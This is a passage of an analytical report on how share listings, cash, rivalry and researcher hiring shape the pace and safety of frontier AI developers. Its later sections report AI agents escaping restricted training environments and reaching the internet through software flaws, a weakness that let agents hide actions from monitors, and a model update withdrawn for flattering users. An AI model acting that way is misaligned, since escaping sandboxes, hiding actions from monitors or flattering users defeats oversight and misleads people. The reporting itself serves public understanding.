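Shareholders have put pressure on Alphabet and Meta, though not always to move faster. In February 2023, Google hurried to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error in an advertisement. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in one day, as Reuters reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023). Investors were worried that Google was falling behind, but they also reacted badly to a careless launch. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell 11 percent the day after the company raised its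 planned AI spending, although it had also announced a large tax charge. Shareholders who want less spending on chips are in effect asking for slower development.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. It also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so its share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a late AI model. Anthropic has no other business, so its shareholders will probably care more about each release.

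OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models every few weeks while both were private, so a company doesn't need public shareholders to move fast. It is harder to tell whether a listing adds to the existing pressure, and most of the useful research on that concerns other industries.

### What listing did to other companies

Companies tend to list just after a run of success, so their performance often drops afterwards whether or not being public affects it. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) studied US firms that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, some of which later withdrew. Firms were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq fell shortly after they filed, which had little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of listing from the effect of being a promising firm.

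Listing didn't change how many patents the firms produced, but later patents cited the firms' patents about 40 percent less, which suggests the inventions were less important. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The firms made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

If a frontier developer followed the same pattern, it would do less original research and rely more on acquisitions and improvements to existing products. It might release products just as often, or more often, while its capabilities advanced more slowly. But Bernstein's method mainly measures the effect on firms that might stay private if the market were weak. Anthropic had ample cash and continued with its share sale after AI shares had fallen, so the finding may not apply to it.

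*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compares listed US firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011. The listed firms invested about half as much relative to their assets. When business opportunities improved, private firms increased investment by more than three times as much as listed firms did. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits the idea that managers cut long-term spending to protect their next earnings report.

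That would make a listed AI developer slower, because it would build fewer data centres. However, most of the private firms in the study were far too small to resemble OpenAI. The result also seems to depend on how much money an industry needs. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard (2016) found the reverse among natural gas producers, where private firms responded less to new opportunities than public ones did, probably because they had less access to capital. AI development, like gas drilling, needs a lot of capital, so a listing is more likely to fund expansion than to restrain it.

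The closest evidence on the worry about safety comes from *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, in which Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017) matched injury records from US workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for each company. Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in firms that only just met or beat the forecast than in firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. In the firms that only just met or beat it, employees had heavier workloads and managers had cut more discretionary spending. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger.

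Caskey and Ozel couldn't assign forecasts to firms at random, so something else, such as a sudden rush of orders, may explain part of the difference. But the same pressure could easily apply to a frontier developer. If a launch in the last week of a quarter would bring in enough revenue to meet the forecast, delaying it two weeks for more testing would mean missing the forecast. Anthropic now faces such forecasts every three months, while OpenAI does not.

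### When money is short

Three other studies examine how a shortage of money affects safety at companies. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell unexpectedly, and dropped after it received unexpected cash. Because injuries moved in both directions, it is less likely that the link exists only because badly run companies have both more debt and more accidents.

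Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam (2017) found a similar pattern in product recalls. Companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, had more frequent and more serious recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure because a company must first discover a fault and admit it. A company desperate for cash may delay doing so, in which case recalls understate the effect of debt.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents the following year, especially the smaller carriers. She estimated that a five-percentage-point rise in operating margin went with about 5 percent fewer accidents. The effect is modest, perhaps because every airline had to meet the same federal safety rules.

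All three studies suggest that money makes companies safer, so the $107 billion that Anthropic raised should reduce its need to cut corners, at least for a few years. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months, well under what it held before the sale. But Caskey and Ozel found that the companies they studied took risks to meet expectations whether or not they were short of cash.

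These two effects may not arrive together, because the cash came at once and the expectations build with every forecast the company meets. Anthropic's long computing contracts also resemble debt. If its revenue stopped growing, it could face both a low share price and large fixed bills, and the studies of indebted companies would become more relevant than they are today.

### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

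These effects can't be assumed to be the same size in AI. Factories have injuries every year, so managers, insurers and regulators soon notice when safety gets worse, and the company faces consequences. A catastrophe of the kind Anthropic describes in its prospectus may come without such warning, so a developer could cut its testing for years and see only higher profits.

Researchers couldn't detect the change from the accident record either. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance of a severe accident every year, and pressure from shareholders raises that chance by 15 percent, the top of Caskey and Ozel's range. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would rise only from 0.5 to 0.575. Researchers would do much better to measure smaller incidents, the length of safety tests and the timing of launches around financial results.

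The financial incentive to prevent harm also weakens as the possible harm grows. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, they lose no more as owners if it is ten times worse. The share price therefore reflects the worst risks least, and Anthropic's founders and trustees have the strongest case for ignoring it when they deal with those risks.

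## How does the bidding for researchers affect the pace?

Anthropic's founders can't stop employees from resigning, even though they can outvote their shareholders. On 30 October 2026, less than three weeks before the company sold its shares, Cat Wu left her job as head of product for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Days later she announced that she would lead product management for OpenAI's core products, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Two other well-known members of her team had resigned the week before.

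Frontier developers routinely hire from one another. Meta spent the most on this, in the summer of 2025, after it had fallen behind the others.

### Meta's campaign

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of freely downloadable models. Many developers found it disappointing, and Meta's reputation suffered further because the version it had entered in a popular public ranking differed from the one people could download. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then began contacting researchers himself.

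Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* gives the dates of Meta's deals and hires. On 12 June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff. By 25 June Meta had recruited the three researchers who set up OpenAI's Zurich office, along with Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model. News of four more recruits from OpenAI came on 28 June, and two days later Meta launched Meta Superintelligence Labs with Wang in charge.

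OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told his staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He said he and Sam Altman were talking day and night with people who had offers, and were adjusting pay. By early August, Meta had approached more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025).

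### Offers and payments

Three sums from that summer became famous, and none of them is a confirmed payment.

Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as $100 million, with even larger yearly pay (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses*, 2025). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called this dishonest at a leaked staff meeting, but conceded that Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles (Shibu, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich recruits, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Meta probably did offer a few people packages of that size, but nobody has shown that anyone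 received that much as a signing bonus.

The second sum is the package of more than $200 million over several years that Meta reportedly gave Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's team for foundation models (large general-purpose models). Pang joined Meta in July 2025. Business Today reported that he left for OpenAI about seven months later. If Meta had paid him evenly over four years, he would have collected about $29 million by then. A large upfront payment would raise that figure, but the terms aren't public.

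The third and largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines Lab. When Murati refused to sell the company to Meta, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. People familiar with the matter told Jin and Hagey that he offered Tulloch up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch declined. Meta's spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said any package depended on the share price rising.

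Tulloch joined Meta that October after all, on undisclosed terms, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. Some later articles, such as one on the French site Clubic, treat the $1.5 billion as his pay, but there is no evidence that Meta repeated the offer.

### Why so few people cost so much

Aaron Sines, a recruiter quoted by Segye Ilbo, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and deploy a large foundation model. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run, the first and most expensive stage of training. Recruiters benefit when clients believe talent is scarce, so the true numbers may be higher. But people can learn this work only where they have thousands of chips to practise on, and few companies have that many.

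Much of what these researchers know isn't written down. Papers and code leave out most of the data a team threw away, the experiments that failed and what the team would change next time. Companies have also started to publish less. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, so rivals depend more on hiring someone who worked on the research.

Even very high pay is small compared with the cost of the computing these people direct. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $11.9 billion at a yearly rate. A $200 million package spread over four years would cost

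$50 million ÷ $11.9 billion ≈ 0.4 percent

of that. A researcher who prevents one badly planned training run could save the company more than a year's pay. The calculation works only for the few people whose decisions affect the whole programme, which is why such offers remain rare.

### Does pay create a need for money?

High salaries add to the money a developer has to raise, but much less than chips do. In OpenAI's plan through 2030, staff and all other non-computing costs together make up less than a quarter of spending. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months, according to Mint, so an average salary of $1 million would take about 15 percent of revenue.

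The bidding for researchers affects start-ups more than larger companies. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion when Meta approached its staff, and matching Meta's reported offer to Tulloch would have committed three-quarters of that to one person. A start-up can compete only by paying mostly in shares, so its next valuation affects how much everyone's pay is worth.

The same applies on a larger scale at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an engineer holds $10 million of her employer's shares and the valuation falls by a fifth because a rival has pulled ahead. Her shares lose $2 million in value, and the rival's job offer becomes more attractive. Managers who want to keep her therefore have a reason to avoid a late launch, even if the delay wouldn't affect customers.

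Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, that buying shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before a listing was one of the attractions drawing people away from Google. Dario Amodei has worried that some recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some researchers told Axios that they had a shrinking amount of time to command such high pay, because AI systems may soon do more of the work. People who believe this want to get the shares soon, and they want the launches that raise the shares' value to come soon too.

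Money doesn't always decide whether researchers stay, though. Wu and her two colleagues resigned just before Anthropic's listing, and an Anthropic researcher quit in September because he feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might be unable to control. A share sale was pending during the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, but many employees were also loyal to Altman, so even there it's unclear how much the money mattered. Nobody has measured whether companies whose staff own more shares release models sooner.

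### Keeping people

Developers try to keep staff in several ways, some of which make employees' wealth depend less on the company's valuation. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years at the company sell back up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. It paid the share price from its March funding round, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who reached both limits still had $8 million in shares, so the sale gave people some security but left most of their wealth dependent on Anthropic's future.

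Companies usually hand over promised shares in stages, which is called *vesting*. Apple reportedly gave many of its hardware designers retention shares worth $200,000 to $400,000 that vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly dropped the six-month wait before new employees received their first shares in late 2025. Faster vesting helps a company recruit because newcomers take less risk, but employees also give up less if they leave. A company that can't use unvested shares to retain people has to keep them interested in the work.

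Listing its shares may change how Anthropic competes for researchers. Once employees can sell on any trading day, they can more easily limit their losses if the price falls, and the company can no longer offer newcomers pre-listing shares, as OpenAI still can. If researchers care about such shares as much as the accounts from 2026 suggest, Anthropic may have to rely more on its models and its reputation to recruit.

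### Know-how that changes employers

In 2024 Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on pretraining models that handle both text and images, moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. 华尔街见闻 credits him with rapid progress there that ByteDance built on to make Seedance, its popular video model. In 2026 a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 joined the rival company Moonshot AI, where he reportedly worked mainly on training models to program by themselves, which had been Z.ai's speciality.

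Some job candidates reveal their current team's methods before they change jobs. In China, job interviews have become the most common source of technical leaks, according to 华尔街见闻. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from applicants. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

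This evidence consists of individual cases, several from anonymous insiders, and the companies involved were also buying chips and hiring many other people. It fits with the short leads in Epoch AI's index, but rivals can also learn a good deal by testing a released model. Nobody has worked out how many weeks one researcher's move between companies saves.

If hiring does shorten leads, it should weaken one incentive to race. In Gan's model it would lower κ, the value of a head start, because a company gains less from a lead that a competitor can close by recruiting its researchers. But hiring may also make a manager less willing to hold back a finished model, because during a three-month delay the people who built it could take the method to a rival, which might launch first.

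### Where researchers choose to work

Zeki Data, a British company that follows the movement of skilled staff, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan published the results in August 2026.

| Developer | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of people who left DeepMind in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
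| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

In spring 2023 DeepMind was still hiring about 12 people for each one who left. A company that hires very quickly will have a high ratio even if many people leave, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of loyalty. Combining it with the growth rate gives a rough estimate of departures as a share of staff at the start of the year:

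OpenAI: 97% ÷ (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21%

Anthropic: 152% ÷ (22 − 1) ≈ 7%

The growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover only 2025, so the estimates could be far off. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic was also better at keeping people, not just growing faster.

Fortune (2025) suggested that Claude's popularity with programmers influenced where engineers went, and that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted others. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised his old employer for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. People familiar with the matter told Jin and Hagey that OpenAI researchers refused Meta's offers partly because they believed OpenAI was closest to building human-level AI. If researchers join the leader, a small lead becomes easier to extend, and κ rises. But researchers also join companies they trust to be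 careful, so a developer that rushed out an unsafe model could lose staff as well as attract them.

Computing power matters to researchers too. Alexandr Wang has claimed that Meta's recruits cared more about the computing power available to each researcher than about pay. He has an obvious interest in playing down the money, but former Google employees give similar accounts in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Andrew Dai left because he couldn't get enough chips to improve how models understand images. Anna Goldie said that Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway, and her start-up got about as much elsewhere.

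Google DeepMind's researchers compete for chips with Google's search business and cloud customers. Those customers include Anthropic, which is also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that many DeepMind researchers are frustrated by their limited access to chips.

To attract these researchers, a developer has to sign large computing contracts, and it later needs more revenue to pay for them. It doesn't necessarily need to release a model first. Several researchers have found what they wanted at start-ups with no leading model, and Meta recruited heavily when its own model was weak.

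A shortage of chips inside a company can also push research towards the next release. Dai said that people at Google who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. In 2024 Google paused some other research for about three months because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their projects.

### When people leave

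Pang's departure from Apple shows how a few resignations can disrupt a small team. His group had only 50 to 60 people, and several colleagues followed him to Meta. About a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025. Apple promoted a successor to Pang and added managers between him and the researchers, then replaced its head of AI in December. The departures and management changes must have taken time away from the work, but Apple was struggling with AI before Pang left, so the resignations can't explain all of its delay.

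Google's experience in 2026 is less clear. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. In August, the chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers founded a start-up, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presented these changes as part of a struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

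SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, thought Google arguably had the world's best model in November 2025 but had fallen far behind by July 2026. Gemini's decline therefore began before most of these famous departures. Staff told Nolan that frustration over Google's place in the race was one reason people left, which suggests that the poor results caused at least some of the resignations. In the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Much of the work on that model may have been finished before the summer, so the full effect of losing these people could still appear in a later one.

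Some of the people who left objected to the pace, or at least to how it had changed their jobs. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that colleagues who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products for Google. A company that puts everyone on the next release may finish it sooner, but it risks losing the people with ideas for later releases.

A planned launch can also keep someone at a company longer. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch decided to leave but waited until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and new models in September 2026. If others do the same, a company may lose staff just after a release, when it would be starting on the next model. A manager who knows that someone important will stay only until the launch also has a small reason to delay it.

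### China's market in 2026

Chinese developers compete for researchers in much the same way but pay less. Ordinary researchers at large companies now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million the year before, according to 华尔街见闻. A few people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Doctoral interns in the most important fields can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day.

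ByteDance lost nearly 70 senior technical staff from Seed, its model-building division, in 2025. It increased its bonus budget by 35 percent and its budget for pay rises by 150 percent, and gave its AI staff special shares that it offers to buy back at a stated price. It also keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a competitor hires away the other. This is expensive, but it limits the delay that a group resignation can cause.

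An employee of another large company described a plan to approach the ten most important people at a rival. If they won't switch, the company encourages them to found start-ups and helps them find investors, because their departure weakens the rival either way. In such cases, part of the money spent on recruiting goes toward delaying a competitor, and hiring can slow one developer without speeding up another.

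Many young Chinese researchers would rather have a chance to help train a record-setting model than a higher salary, because the experience will make them more valuable later. That gives even a small developer a reason to aim for the top of the rankings.

### What Meta's money bought

Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the lab's launch and a year after Llama 4. Unlike Llama, Muse Spark isn't freely downloadable. Meta has since released several more models, and 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) describes the recent ones as competitive and mentions a very cheap programming agent. The hiring probably helped, but Meta also spent heavily on chips, and we can't know what its old team would have built with them.

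Meta's high pay did not stop some recruits from leaving. Pang left before Meta had released anything from the new laboratory. Tulloch stayed for about eleven months, according to Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor*. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. Meta was still hiring while its earlier recruits were leaving, so it had to keep paying for much the same small group of people.

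Meta hired at least seven members of Thinking Machines' founding team, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), and OpenAI hired others. The start-up still grew from about 50 employees to around 130 and released a product, so it was evidently able to replace the people who left, though perhaps not their experience.

The Scale AI deal was similar to an *acquihire*, in which a company hires another firm's key staff, and often licenses its technology, without buying the firm outright. Google did this in 2024 when it paid more than $2 billion for Shazeer and part of his team at Character.ai, a chatbot start-up. Shazeer stayed less than two years before leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In 2025 Google hired Varun Mohan, the head of the coding start-up Windsurf, in a deal reportedly worth $2.4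 billion.

Acquihires can reduce the number of independent developers. Character.ai had trained its own large models, and after the deal it relied more on those of other companies. Meta's campaign had the opposite effect if it brought a weakened developer back into contention. Gan's model gives a sense of how much an extra competitor might matter. With four companies instead of three, and the prize still worth three losers' businesses, its share of the total falls from 1/2 to 3/7, and the racing hurdle becomes

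4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 ≈ 10.6% a month,

compared with 8.25 percent before. The extra competitor makes each company less willing to wait. If moving staff also spread know-how faster and so reduced κ by about a quarter, the hurdle would return to where it started.

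## What have companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

The table compares the best-documented cases in which an AI company had to choose between keeping to a schedule and dealing with a safety concern first. Most involve OpenAI, probably because more of its internal disputes have become public, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry.

| Case | Decision | Documented reason | Result | What else could explain it |
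|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Dismiss Sam Altman | Loss of trust in him | Altman back within five days, after pressure from staff and investors | The board's failure to explain itself |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Launch on a fixed date | A deadline, according to staff | About a week for the main safety tests | A modest step up from the previous model |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Give testers less time | Competition, according to people involved in testing | No robust assessment by an outside evaluator | More efficient tests |
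| "Code red", December 2025 | Move staff to ChatGPT | Google's Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 launched ten days later | Months of earlier work on the model |
| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Stop higher-risk training tasks | Security failures | Several weeks without those tasks | Legal and political risk |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Stop some training | Security failures | Two weeks, then 11 days, without that training | Legal and political risk |
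| Meta's Muse delay, 2026 | Launch later | Safety and security concerns | A later launch | An unfinished model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancel the launch | Worse results on honesty and on staying within permission | A stronger Astra up to seven weeks later than planned | A poor product for business customers |

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their duty to the company's mission, not to investors. The board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman and three senior researchers, including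 Jakub Pachocki, resigned that day.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Late on Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

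On Monday, November 20, 2023, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal three days before the letter.

The staff wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, which made their threat to resign much more credible because they had jobs to go to. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to use its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there, leaving the board in charge of a company with almost no employees.

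Many of the staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value at the start of the year. If OpenAI had collapsed, the sale would have too. Nobody can separate this motive from loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, since all three led people to sign the same letter. The board also gave the staff little reason to take its side, and it might have kept some of their support if it had published its evidence.

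Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

Safety was part of the dispute between Altman and the board, but it probably wasn't the immediate cause of his dismissal. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

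Toner gave a different emphasis in May 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. In one such case, described in Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three new features for GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Weeks before the board dismissed him, Altman had also objected to *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper that Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude and argued that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed rivals to cut corners.

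Staff and investors overturned the board's choice of chief executive. They did not force a release, since the board had not tried to delay one. But a board that can't enforce its choice of chief executive would also struggle to enforce a long delay that the same people opposed.

### Testing against a deadline

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for about six months before the launch in March 2023. It allowed much less time for GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024, employees told the Washington Post that the company had planned a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. The safety team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, into about a week.

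OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for its teams. More testing time might not have changed the decision to launch, because OpenAI's later safety report rated the model's overall risk as "medium", and the company's policy at the time blocked a release only at "high" or above. The model was also about as capable on text as GPT-4 Turbo, which was already on sale, so there was less new to test. The deadline probably affected how much OpenAI knew about the model on launch day more than whether it launched.

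In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, agreed that testing took less time but said this was because it had become more efficient. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had assigned more computing power and staff to the tests.

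METR, an organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models, wrote that it had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models and could not robustly assess their capabilities. Greater efficiency may explain why OpenAI's own tests became faster, but automating those tests does little to speed up METR's. METR also had no access to the models' internal reasoning, which more time alone would not have solved.

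The companies' own documents contain other signs of haste. OpenAI tested o1, its first reasoning model, for dangerous capabilities using near-final versions rather than the released one. Heidecke told CNBC that the later changes were too small to matter. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without the usual document describing its safety tests. It published an incomplete document three weeks later and added the results on dangerous capabilities at the end of April.

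A month before that launch, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff in a memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and complained that the company's products had too many filters. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The memo shows pressure to move faster, but a late report doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

In spring 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o because users who had tried it liked it, even though some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people excessively, and later called the launch "the wrong call". Nobody has reported that a deadline or a rival's launch played a part. Managers gave more weight to popularity than to the testers' doubts, which a company that competes for users can easily do even when it has plenty of time.

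### Code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December, Altman told staff that OpenAI was in a "code red". According to press accounts of his memo, the company moved people onto ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant.

GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, but executives had overruled them. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but had not set its date, because the company had been working on the model for many months.

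Simo is surely right that OpenAI didn't build the model in ten days. Competition moved the launch forward by a few days or weeks at most. The episode is good evidence that a rival's success affects release dates. It is weak evidence that a rival's success makes releases less safe, because the employees reportedly wanted a better product, not more safety tests.

OpenAI postponed advertising, which would have brought in money, and put its standing against Google first. A company worried mainly about cash would have had good reason to continue with the advertising work. In Gan's terms, the prize and the value of a head start seem to have mattered more that month than the cost of waiting.

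OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 may be a case where safety and speed conflicted. It came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted, and OpenAI was raising money that month. Less than four weeks earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

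OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. There is no public evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests to meet the date. The company also had an ordinary reason to launch in November, because its best model had fallen behind Google's.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training got out of their restricted environments and reached external computer systems. Both companies responded by stopping some of their work.

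OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, including the training that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra launched six days later. Altman said that the model had needed "some extra time" to meet safety standards, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

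A broader pause began on 20 September and also covered internal use of the most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, moved between systems and reached the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI fixed the problems and barred the models from the internet before resuming training on 1 October.

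The pauses did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, both during the September pause, according to OpenAI's list of releases. A company can keep launching models it has already trained, so a short break in training may not affect customers for weeks, if at all.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not report this until 23 October. For three weeks, a rival that had matched the pause could have been falling behind without knowing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when companies learn of each other's progress late. Politicians may not have known that training had resumed either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to continue the pause until independent oversight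 existed.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It still launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so the pause had no obvious effect on its releases.

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can manage such concerns on their own. It is hard to judge how much Meta gave up without knowing whether the model was otherwise ready.

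All these companies also had self-interested reasons to stop. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator, so OpenAI would want to repair its security even if it cared only about profit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses also followed incidents, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop for a danger that had not yet caused one.

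### The model OpenAI decided not to release

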